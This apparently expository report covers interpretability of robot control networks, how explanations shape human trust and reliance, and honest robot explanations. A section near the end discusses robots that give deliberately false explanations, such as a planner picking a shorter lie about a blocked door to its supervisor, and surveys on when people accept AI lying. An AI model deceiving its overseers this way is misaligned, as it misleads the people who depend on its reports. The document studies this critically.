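Suppose the activation is again (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or from 5 of the third alone. Training penalises total strength, so it favours using the third alone. If this activation occurs whenever there is a hand in the doorway, the third feature comes to stand for the hand, although neither number in the activation does so alone.

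Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features for OpenVLA's 4,096 numbers. Only about 50 features were active at a time. The features come without names, and usually a person names each one by looking at the moments when it is strongest and deciding what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues used a rule instead. A feature gets a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", only if the name is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name must then pass the same test on new recordings.

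An autoencoder can rebuild activations almost perfectly and still lose information the robot needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenVLA, and it captured 99.9% of the variation in that layer's activations. When they put the rebuilt activations into the running network, its success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a tiny error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5, a model that outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95% in the same test.

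### Three claims about a feature

Reports that researchers have "found" a feature for something can mean quite different things:

| Claim | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The feature goes with a behaviour | compare its strength with labelled recordings | it is active when the robot stops for a hand |
| Changing the feature changes the behaviour | set its strength while the robot runs, which researchers call steering | raising it makes the robot stop |
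| The feature explains behaviour in a new situation | use it to predict cases that played no part in finding it | in another kitchen, it shows whether and why the robot will stop |

An accident is nearly always a new situation, so an investigator needs the third claim, which is the hardest to establish.

Knowing when a feature is active isn't always enough to predict what raising it will do. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that was reliably active when the arm was about to move in a certain direction. When they raised it, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, the opposite of what an engineer who knew only when the feature was active would have expected. In OpenVLA, by contrast, raising a feature produced the movement it was named for in 12 of 14 kinds of movement.

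### Steering speed and height

Häon and colleagues steered robots without an autoencoder. Part of each layer of a robot's model adds up fixed lists of numbers, each weighted according to the input. Because these models were built from models that handle language, the researchers could translate each list into the words it makes more likely. One list from the model underlying π0, for example, makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. They selected groups of lists whose words suggested ideas such as "slow" or "up" and held those lists' weights at a constant value while the robot worked.

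They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of tests for robot arms. On average, the "fast" groups made the arm move about 28% further than the "slow" groups did. They then trained π0-FAST on their own recordings of carrying toys at various heights and speeds, and tried the same thing on a real UR5 arm. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference, perhaps because normal movements were already high and fast for this robot.

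The speed result is weaker than it sounds because the arm never carried out the steered movements. To compare all versions fairly, the researchers computed what each steered version would have done but had the arm make only the unsteered movements. The experiment therefore did not show how a steered arm behaves once its own slower movements change what its cameras record.

This is good evidence that changing these groups changes movement, but much weaker evidence that the groups explain ordinary movement. The researchers chose the lists by their words rather than by when the robot used them. They also warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same list may mean something else in another model or task. An investigator asking why an arm moved too slowly would need to know which of these applied.

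### Features that carry over to other scenes

A feature can explain a new situation only if it isn't tied to one old recording. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) sorted features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many scenes, and memorised ones, which respond to a particular scene or recording. In models trained on LIBERO, about 97% of π0.5's features and 99.5% of OpenVLA's counted as memorised. When π0.5 was trained on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot recordings, the figure was 89%.

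Some of the general features affected the robot's behavior in ways that matched when they were normally active. One was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp, and when the researchers increased that feature's activation, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Increasing another, which was normally active while the robot carried something, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But many features with equally clear activation patterns had little effect or an unpredictable one.

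The high percentages are open to dispute, partly because the program that sorted the features learned from only 30 hand-labelled examples per dataset. Ahmed and colleagues also blame the earlier study's use of autoencoders on an average over all image patches and words. When Ahmed and colleagues kept the patches and words separate, many features kept their labels on a task that had not been used to find them.

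To study the same question, Grant and colleagues recorded a robot's activations during one task. They then replaced the network's activations wholesale with the recorded ones while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 simulated runs with π0.5, the arm followed the first task's movements 99.6% of the time. The figure was only 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

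They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The arm switched to the old task in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched without the inserted activations. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, where it grasped nothing or picked up the wrong block.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these networks learn movement programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, because the researchers overwrote the last two of 18 layers in the part of π0.5 that computes movement with old activations, which is close to replaying the old movement. Without the old activations, the real arm went to the moved object.

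Simpler tests of behaviour, which an engineer can run without looking inside the network, give more direct evidence that the robot relies on the scene. When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 97% of 30 runs.

### Features matched to events

Jin and colleagues wanted to find important features without a person having to interpret each one. Their program first marks the key moments in a robot's movement, such as the points where the gripper changes course. It groups similar moments from different runs into events, then ranks features by how sharply their strength changes at those events. The researchers tested the top features by setting them to zero, one at a time:

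| Part of the network | Success before | Top event-matched features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part | about 97% | 94% to 96% | about 96% |
| π0.5, movement part | 96.4% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 96% |

In OpenVLA, matching features to events clearly helped find the ones that mattered. Features that were simply very active near an event mattered much less, and removing them left the success rate at 63.8%. In the vision and language part of π0.5, no single feature mattered much, possibly because several features carry the same information. In the movement part, removing almost any highly ranked feature ruined the robot's performance, whether or not the ranking used events.

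Removing a feature chosen for one task also hurt other tasks almost as much, so the features are not specific to their events and probably contribute to handling objects in general. A feature can be necessary for an action without explaining why the robot took that action.

Turning features up or down was more informative. Raising one feature in π0.5 made the robot lift a bowl about 7 centimetres higher while still completing the task. Raising another, picked at random, added about 6 centimetres. The researchers say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

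### Features with several dimensions

A feature from a sparse autoencoder has a single strength, which suits a fact such as "the gripper is closed" better than a quantity such as the gripper's position in the room. An autoencoder tends to split a position among several features, each covering one region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests an alternative in which each feature is a block of numbers, for example three. The overall magnitude of the numbers shows how strongly the feature is present, and their relative values show which position or variety it represents.

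The researchers trained both kinds of feature on about 52 million activations from 45,344 recordings. They then told a robot to put one object, such as an apple, in a basket, and changed a few features in the network so that the robot would take another object, such as a banana. In 60 trials with the objects in random places, the robot went for the new object every time with block features and completed the task in 93% of trials, compared with 88% and 75% with ordinary features. But when the researchers changed where the network located objects in the image, ordinary features carried over to new scenes better, though the method needed more of them.

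A second experiment comes closest to explaining behaviour in new situations. In a small set of their own runs, the researchers found a feature in π0.5 that was active when a robot recovered from a missed grasp. They used it to find similar moments in DROID, then retrained the model so that it did not learn from the movements at those moments, which made up 1.4% of the training data. If the feature identified recovery, the retrained model should be worse at recovering from missed grasps.

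To test this, the researchers closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The paper gives two sets of figures for the average time, which rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds in one and from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds in the other. Removing the same amount of training data at random raised it only to 4.3 seconds. The new robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. The feature therefore predicted the effect of a change in training, but it explained a habit of the robot rather than a particular failure.

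### What investigators could conclude about one accident

Ahmed and colleagues have tried to explain individual failures. Their system tracks the named features while a robot works, raises an alarm when their pattern differs from that of successful runs, and has a language model describe the features responsible. If the gripper closes before reaching a bowl, for example, the features may show that the network was preparing to close it before any feature for "gripper near the bowl" became active.

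The alarm works much better than the description of the failure. In simulation, the alarm caught 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. The description gave the right type of failure for only a third of the failures caught. For OpenVLA, 15 of 48 descriptions were right. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, 3 of 8 descriptions were right, and the system often confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to put it in place.

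In the case of the hand in the dishwasher door, investigators with a full log and a copy of the network could first check that the network produces the same movement again, then remove the hand from the images and rerun it. If the door closes the same way with and without the hand, and the edit changed nothing else that matters, the hand had no influence on that movement. This is probably the firmest conclusion available today, and it doesn't require interpreting any features. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) also argues for changing the real inputs and following the effects through a whole run, because feature studies don't directly measure when each input matters.

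Features could add some evidence. If a well-tested "hand" feature was active, the network probably detected the hand and closed the door anyway. An engineer could also increase the feature's activation in the same scene and see whether the door stops. If it does, the network can stop the door for a hand, and the investigators can look for why it didn't.

Experts learn much less from an inactive feature than from an active one. Ahmed and colleagues' rule lets a feature keep its name even if it is active on only 5% of the occasions when the name applies, so an inactive "hand" feature doesn't show that the network missed the hand. The autoencoder may not even have a "hand" feature, because it learns from earlier recordings, and few of those are likely to show a hand in a closing door.

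Investigators could not conclude that the network "thought the doorway was clear", or that one feature caused the accident. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the cases they tried, depending on the model, which suggests that networks often store the same information in several places. A court should be especially wary of fluent descriptions that a language model wrote from a list of features, since in the best test so far, most of them misidentified the type of failure.

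### What one network takes away

| Question | Modular robot | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot detect the hand? | read the perception program's message | test a probe or feature, which may be wrong |
| Would it have stopped if it had? | change the message and rerun the planner | edit the image or raise a feature, which may change other things too |
| Which part failed? | replay each program separately | no separate part to replay |
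| Has the repair worked? | test the changed program and its effect on the others | train the network again and retest every task |

With a learned controller, engineers mainly lose the clear boundary between parts. In a hand-programmed system, programmers decide in advance what a message such as "doorway clear" means, and the planner receives no other information about the doorway, so an engineer who changes the message knows exactly what has changed. In a learned controller, the meaning of a feature is only what someone has worked out after training, and the same information may reach the movement by another route.

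If the modular robot's perception program is a neural network, the difference is smaller than it appears in the table, though the engineer then needs the uncertain methods only for that program, which has one job. A maker who wants a single network to control the arm can keep part of this advantage by adding a separate program that detects hands and can stop the door. Engineers could then check that program's messages to see whether it detected the hand and sent a stop command, even if nobody could explain what the network was doing.

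## What explanations change in the people who hear them

An engineer can check a robot's explanation against its log or run tests on its network, but an owner usually has only the explanation, so its value depends on what the owner does after hearing it. Developers often report that people liked an explanation or trusted the robot more because of it. Neither result shows that people will follow the robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

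### Satisfaction, trust, prediction and reliance

| Outcome | Usual measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | ratings of whether the explanation was useful, complete and detailed enough | whether the explanation was true |
| Trust | ratings of how reliable or capable the robot seems | whether the robot deserves the rating |
| Prediction | guesses about the robot's next action | whether the person would step in if that action was a mistake |
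| Reliance | how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice | why they decided as they did |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

People can trust a robot highly and still rely on it very poorly. Suppose a kitchen robot tells its owner that 100 portions of leftovers are safe to eat, but 10 are spoiled. An owner who trusts the robot completely eats all 100 and so makes 90 correct decisions. A more careful owner rejects 8 of the spoiled portions and 5 good ones, making 93 correct decisions. Their scores are close, and the first owner would rate the robot higher, despite eating 10 spoiled portions instead of 2.

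Trust should also vary with what the robot can do. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether its grasps succeed 60% or 90% of the time. Another user may assume that a robot that grasps well will also hand things over safely. An average trust rating would not reveal either mistake. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommended combining a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, but according to Pagliarani and colleagues, robot researchers still rely almost entirely on ratings that people give once, after a brief encounter.

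### Explanations that improve one outcome and not another

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured trust and prediction in the same people. Their two-armed robot had learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations. One part of its software planned sequences of named actions such as "grasp", "push" and "twist". Another part, a neural network, predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The forces matter because video doesn't show how hard someone is pushing on a safety cap.

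The 150 participants watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once. Four of the five groups also received an explanation. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle, then watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly picked the robot's next action from eight options. Pure guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The supplementary data give these averages:

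| What people saw with the first videos | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Live display of the planned actions | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live display of the forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary at the end | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The display of planned actions raised both prediction and trust scores, with or without the forces. The written summary helped people predict the robot but did not increase their trust, so a developer who tested only for trust would have discarded it.

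That developer would probably also have dropped the force display, whose effects were not statistically significant. Yet on the bottle with the most difficult cap, the force model alone opened more bottles than the action planner alone. The display that people trust most may therefore leave out what the robot most needed to succeed. Edmonds and colleagues did not compare the trust ratings with the robot's success rate, so it isn't clear whether a rating of 82 was more accurate than one of 72.

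Satisfaction and trust are harder to separate. In October 2026, Young, Lian and colleagues tested a four-legged robot that leads blind people by a harness handle (*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*). Using phrases of at most eight words, a language model announced obstacles and, in two of the three versions, the planned path. Twelve people walked with each version twice and filled in questionnaires after every walk. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks.

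The correlation between satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot was 0.949, so the two ratings shared about 90% of their variation. Good explanations may have created trust, but anyone who enjoyed a walk would probably have rated both highly, and the trust questionnaire also asked about the robot's communication. The best-rated version, which announced obstacles and the path every three seconds, averaged 3.81 out of 5 for trust and 3.74 for satisfaction, compared with 3.49 and 3.26 for a version that spoke every two seconds. Only the difference in satisfaction remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study did not measure whether people resisted when the robot led them the wrong way.

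### Following a robot that may be wrong

Researchers who want to measure reliance need a robot that makes mistakes. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) used a simulated scout robot that accompanied people through a town on a computer screen. Each person completed three missions of eight buildings each. The robot reported whether a building was safe, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

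One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of its reports was wrong. Some robots gave only a verdict, some added a confidence level such as "78% confident", and others listed what each sensor had detected. A program took these explanations directly from the robot's calculations. If the microphone picked up a threat that the camera had missed, for example, the robot's confidence fell.

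The analysis covered 140 people, with 18 to 31 for each version. The faulty robot produced these averages:

| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the faulty robot, but this total mixes right advice with wrong advice. The averages allow a rough separation. Let *r* be the share of right reports that people followed and *w* the share of wrong ones. If one report in six is wrong, then

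- recommendations followed = (5/6)*r* + (1/6)*w*
- correct decisions = (5/6)*r* + (1/6)(1 − *w*)

Solving these equations for each column gives:

| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reports followed (*r*) | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong reports followed (*w*) | 57% | 28% | 34% |

By this estimate, the explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The figures are approximate, partly because people who restarted a mission heard some reports again. Without explanations, people did worse than if they had followed every recommendation, which would have made them right about 83% of the time. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a similar experiment with four kinds of explanation, in which better explanations of the faulty robot were again associated with better decisions.

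People were worse at judging their own understanding. Those who heard a confidence level rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who heard only a verdict. But a confidence level contains no information about how the robot decides, and these people could not have told an engineer that the camera was at fault.

An explanation had less effect on decisions in a study of a healthcare robot. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues showed 176 people a video of a Furhat, a talking robot head, reminding a user at 4 p.m. to take medication. The user remembers the time as 5 p.m. In the low-transparency version, the robot only states the scheduled time. In the high-transparency version, it also gives details from its records, including that the time had been changed from an iPad on the family's shared account.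 Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's time. The share was 73% with low transparency and 63% with high transparency, but the difference was not significant. With groups of this size, the true effect of high transparency could be anything from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of 3, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of the explanation. Trust ratings were also similar across the versions.

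The explanation changed what people thought had gone wrong. With low transparency, 50% blamed the user's memory, compared with 22% when the robot explained itself. The share who suspected that somebody had changed the robot's information rose from 5% to 35%. These beliefs were closely linked to whether people followed the robot. Of those who blamed the user's memory, 87% followed it, compared with 34% of those who suspected a change to its information.

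The researchers call the overall pattern overtrust, which is debatable because the video never reveals which time was correct, and trusting a written schedule over one's memory is often sensible. The participants also had no memory of their own to go on, only a line in a script. The stronger evidence of overtrust is that 16 of the 35 people who blamed a fault in the robot still chose the time it gave.

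People can follow a robot even when they say they don't trust it. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants obeyed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, although they rated it less reliable. Repeated failure did make people less cooperative in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), where 90% were willing to give a robot another task after one failure but only 63% after two. When the robot reacted to its errors with facial expressions and sounds, people felt better about the interaction, but their belief in its reliability only partly recovered.

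### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may take a robot's ability to explain itself as evidence that it is good at its job. If they do, an explanation would raise their trust in both right and wrong advice, and would do the most harm when the robot is wrong.

The scout robot's trust ratings fit this objection. People rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 when it stated its confidence, close to the 6.39 they gave the perfect robot when it explained nothing. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. That is plausible, since people made better decisions with the explanations, but the robot was no better at detecting gunmen.

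Confident delivery can have a similar effect. Both blind or visually impaired participants in the guide-dog study said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". Yet the robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and it failed to detect walls and support beams, which some participants bumped into. Even good manners may be enough to earn trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025), people solved puzzles after seeing a robot's recommended answers, but were not told whether their own answers or the robot's were right.

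Experiments with software give more direct evidence because they separate right advice from wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning from an AI system increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. Laypeople were generally more prone to over-reliance than experienced tutors, but not when they saw only the written reasoning. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers helped them on questions the model had got right, but did not help significantly on questions it had got wrong.

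The scout robot's explanations probably worked better because they changed when the robot was wrong. They showed lower confidence or conflicting sensor readings, which people could use as a warning. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may read just like an argument for a right one. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) identifies this risk in explanations from language models. An owner could learn more from the camera image of the dishwasher door, or from hearing that the robot is only 60% sure the door is closed, than from a fluent argument.

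Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object to explanations that developers add to an opaque system to win users' trust, and want qualified experts to verify the system's performance instead. Verification would be better evidence than any explanation that a robot usually recognises a closed door. But the owner can sometimes learn from a good explanation whether the robot is right about the door today, which verification can't show.

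### Telling people about limits and uncertainty

The scout experiment is the best evidence here that stating uncertainty helps people rely on a robot correctly. The method depends on the robot being less confident when it is wrong, as the scout was on some of those occasions. A robot that says "90% sure" and is right only 60% of the time would make over-reliance worse. Stating confidence may also make people less likely to follow a robot that is always right. People followed the perfect scout robot 88% of the time when it stated its confidence and 93% when it didn't, though that difference was not significant.

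A developer can also describe a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. The largest recent test of this idea used skin images rather than robots. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (May 2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 418 people from across the United Kingdom. Each person saw 15 predictions by an AI system about whether a mark on the skin was melanoma. Each prediction came with a score for its likely reliability and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. People rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, both from 0 to 100.

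The researchers gave five groups different introductions. The first group saw no examples, the second saw examples of confident predictions, the third saw examples of unconfident ones, and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

This warning had a modest effect. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it changed how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance, but only on some of the six performance measures. It had no effect on general trust questionnaire scores once the researchers controlled for factors such as people's prior willingness to trust AI. The warned group also did not differ significantly from the group that saw both kinds of example without a warning, so the examples may explain part of the effect.

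The 15 cases a person happened to see mattered more than the introductions. On average, the cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and real performance, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience of individual cases influences people more than advance information. But this result may partly be arithmetic, because if everybody gave a trust rating of about 70, the average in this study, the gap would depend on how accurate the system was on their cases. The cases explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

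People's trust also did not become better matched to the system's performance with practice. This is weak evidence about household robots, because the participants never learned which predictions were correct, whereas an owner can see a robot drop a cup. Pagliarani and colleagues propose first sessions in which new users learn the robot's limits from such experience before using it unsupervised. They also want studies longer than one session, because people may come to overtrust a robot after many uneventful handovers.

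### "What if" questions and checks by the user

An owner can ask a "what if" question in advance, such as what the robot would do if a child reached into the dishwasher. The answer should help the owner predict the robot's behavior, and the owner can later compare it with what the robot does. If the robot has a learned controller, though, the answer may be a guess, and the owner might not find out until a child reaches in.

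It is less clear that such questions reduce over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of making people think critically about an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. The group that did the "what if" exercise missed errors most often, and the group that examined the plan's assumptions missed them least often. This was the only significant difference in over-reliance between groups. Checking a writing plan is quite different from questioning a robot, but the result suggests that a robot might do better to name the facts it relies on and ask the user to confirm them.

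Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely less on an AI's advice if they must commit to their own judgement before seeing it. Withholding the advice altogether can also help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check factual claims on which an AI system had low confidence. Only showing the evidence and search results without the system's verdict helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the claims the system had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it.

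A medication robot could apply this by showing that someone had changed the schedule and asking the user to read the label on the box before it suggested a time. Nobody would want to do this for every cup, so a designer would have to reserve checks for decisions that could hurt someone or for times when the robot has recently made mistakes. Some users may also be unable to check. A blind person can't see whether the robot's turn exists, and a patient with dementia may have no reliable memory to compare with the schedule. The robot would then need to ask somebody else or be reliable enough to work without the check.

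## Whether one account can serve both non-experts and experts

Owners who can't check a robot's explanation depend on experts to check it for them, which would be easiest if both used the same account. But a short account leaves out causes an investigator may need, and a complete one is too long to read. In *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, which introduced the narration system RONAR, a household task produced about 1,018 frames of data on average.

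A robot can instead fit its account to each listener, but each rewording may make the account less accurate. Gebellí and colleagues built a system that shortens familiar explanations by prompting a language model to adapt the original "without changing its core idea". The prompt contains the explanation and what the user may already know, but not the robot's log. Suppose the original is "The dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it while I'm holding cups." If the model wrongly shortens this to "As you know, I can't carry cups to the dishwasher", it can't check the new sentence against the log.

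### Telling a simplification from a falsehood

Every useful explanation leaves something out, so an omission doesn't make it dishonest. A simplified explanation is more likely to be acceptable when an engineer can trace the fact it cites to the robot's record, and when the robot would have acted differently if that fact had been different.

Suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't go to the table first. The log shows a closed dishwasher, a low battery, and a rule about the empty gripper. The way to the table was clear.

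| The robot's answer | In the record? | If the fact had been different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it while I'm holding cups." | yes | with the door open, the robot would have gone to the table | true simplification |
| "My battery is low." | yes | with a full battery, it would still have gone to the dishwasher | misleading |
| "A chair is blocking the table." | no | there was no chair, and it went to the dishwasher anyway | false |

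The top answer leaves out the camera image, the wheel commands and the distances, but the owner can use it to predict what the robot will do next time. The battery answer is true, but it isn't why the robot acted as it did. An owner who accepted this explanation would charge the robot and see it do the same thing the next day.

One part of a sentence can also pass the checks while another part fails. If a programmer had simply written the steps in that order, the robot would still go to the table when the door was open, so the part about the door passes. But a robot with a second, free arm would also go to the dishwasher first, so the part about full hands fails.

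Neither check catches a camera error or an account that leaves out a failure, such as a dropped cup, so the robot also needs a rule to report its failures without being asked.

### Deliberately false explanations

A false explanation can be shorter than a true one, as Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, show with an imagined robot in a damaged building. Its supervisor, Dave, is outside and has only the original floor plan. He asks for a photo of the swimming pool and can't see why the robot has planned such a roundabout route. The robot uses model reconciliation, which corrects the listener's idea of the situation until the plan makes sense. It could give any of these answers:

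| Answer | Corrections to Dave's floor plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the way in two places | 2 | true |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | false, because it denies a door on the robot's map |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | false, because it invents an obstacle |

Each answer leaves Dave without a better route to suggest, so a program that looked only for the shortest convincing answer would choose a lie. Dave might then rule out the door when he plans a route for rescuers.

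Even the true answer is incomplete. Dave later notices that a collapsed wall has opened another route to the pool and asks why the robot didn't use it. The robot then has to add that this route is blocked too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that one could call such minimal explanations lies by omission, because they may rely on the listener's false beliefs. The book uses "lie" only for information that the system knows to be false. That distinction is reasonable, but if a robot has left a false belief uncorrected, it should correct it once the listener starts to rely on it.

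Inventing an explanation takes a planner more computation than finding a true one. If the planner can use any combination of statements from two models with 20 statements each, it has up to 2⁴⁰ possibilities, more than a trillion. A true explanation has only 1,024 possibilities when the models differ in ten statements. Denying that something exists is easier, because the planner only has to delete statements.

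Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that somebody has to program these lies on purpose. That is reassuring about planning software, but a language model can invent a reason without anyone intending it.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, the same researchers, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, asked 147 people about such lies. Participants imagined a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, to save time, a team member falsely says a door is blocked instead of listing all the rubble. Some participants judged a person who lied to a human teammate, others judged a robot that lied to a human, and others judged a person who lied to a robot.

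People were fairly receptive to the white lie, and about 60% approved when the listener was a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell in both cases where the listener was human, including the one most relevant here, a robot lying to a person.

ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) overstated public support when it reported that the public had a positive view of AI lying for the greater good. Across all the scenarios, people split into a group for and a group against, with no consensus. They were also judging an emergency in which lives were at stake and communication was limited, and a kitchen robot rarely faces either condition.

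Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem with medicine, where doctors once deceived patients for their own good and now do so much less. When treatment failed after a deception, courts almost always ruled against the doctor because the patient had not properly consented. The researchers conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent to it in advance. A robot that must keep something confidential can more simply tell the person that it can't answer.

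### Graded detail from one source

To limit drift, a designer can keep a single record and let each listener choose how much of it to hear. In 2016, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization*, did this for a wheeled robot that carries objects and accompanies visitors at Carnegie Mellon University. Their "verbalization space" has three settings:

- **Abstraction** is the vocabulary. At the lowest of four levels, the robot gives map coordinates. The next levels use distances and times, then left and right turns, and finally the names of rooms and corridors.
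- **Locality** is the part of the route the listener cares about: all of it, one floor or building, or the area around one landmark.
- **Specificity** is the amount of detail, from one overall statement to a statement for each floor or for every stretch of the route.

These settings give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to describe a route. The program takes the route, cuts it to the part requested, divides that part into segments and fills in a prepared sentence for each one. Here is one trip, from an office on the third floor to one on the seventh, at two settings:

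| | For a researcher | For a person walking with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | names of places | distances and times |
| Locality | whole route | seventh floor |
| Specificity | every stretch | one overall statement |
| Result | seven linked statements: office 3201, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, the kitchen, another corridor, office 7416 | "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." |

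When a listener asks for more detail, the robot switches to another setting, as Veloso explains in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016). The original description and the more detailed one come from the same route, so they can't contradict each other, and an engineer can check either one against the map.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the program on 24 routes. The most detailed versions averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the overall statements averaged 10 to 18. The researchers counted words and numbers but did not ask anyone whether the descriptions were useful.

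None of the 36 settings includes a reason, so even from the longest version, an investigator would learn that the robot took the bridge but not why it avoided another corridor. The test also used planned routes, and the program does not distinguish planned routes from completed ones. If a developer gave the program the original plan after the robot had taken a detour, the robot would describe a corridor it never used.

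In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended the idea to a humanoid in a kitchen. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) describes a later design that stores a robot's memories as a tree, with raw sensor data at the bottom and summaries of events and goals higher up. If a summary is wrong, an engineer can follow its branch down to the data. This matters because a language model condensed some details when the researchers used a real robot.

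Graded detail works for both non-experts and experts only if the expert's level includes the unfiltered record. RONAR offers three levels of detail. Alert mode reports only what needs attention, info mode gives a short summary without numbers or part names, and debug mode includes both. All three modes describe only "key events" that a program selects from the data. When the program kept about 251 of the 1,018 frames, the selected events captured 74% of the failures, and when it kept only 19, they captured 62%. An expert who read only the debug text could therefore miss a large share of the failures.

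### One live display for both

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson's *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (2017) describes ABOD3, a working version of the blinking diagram they had proposed for following a robot's plan as it runs. ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree on a screen, and each part gradually dims after the robot has used it. A developer can open the lower branches to look for a fault, or hide them so that a casual observer sees only the main goals. Both views use the same stream of reports from the robot's planner.

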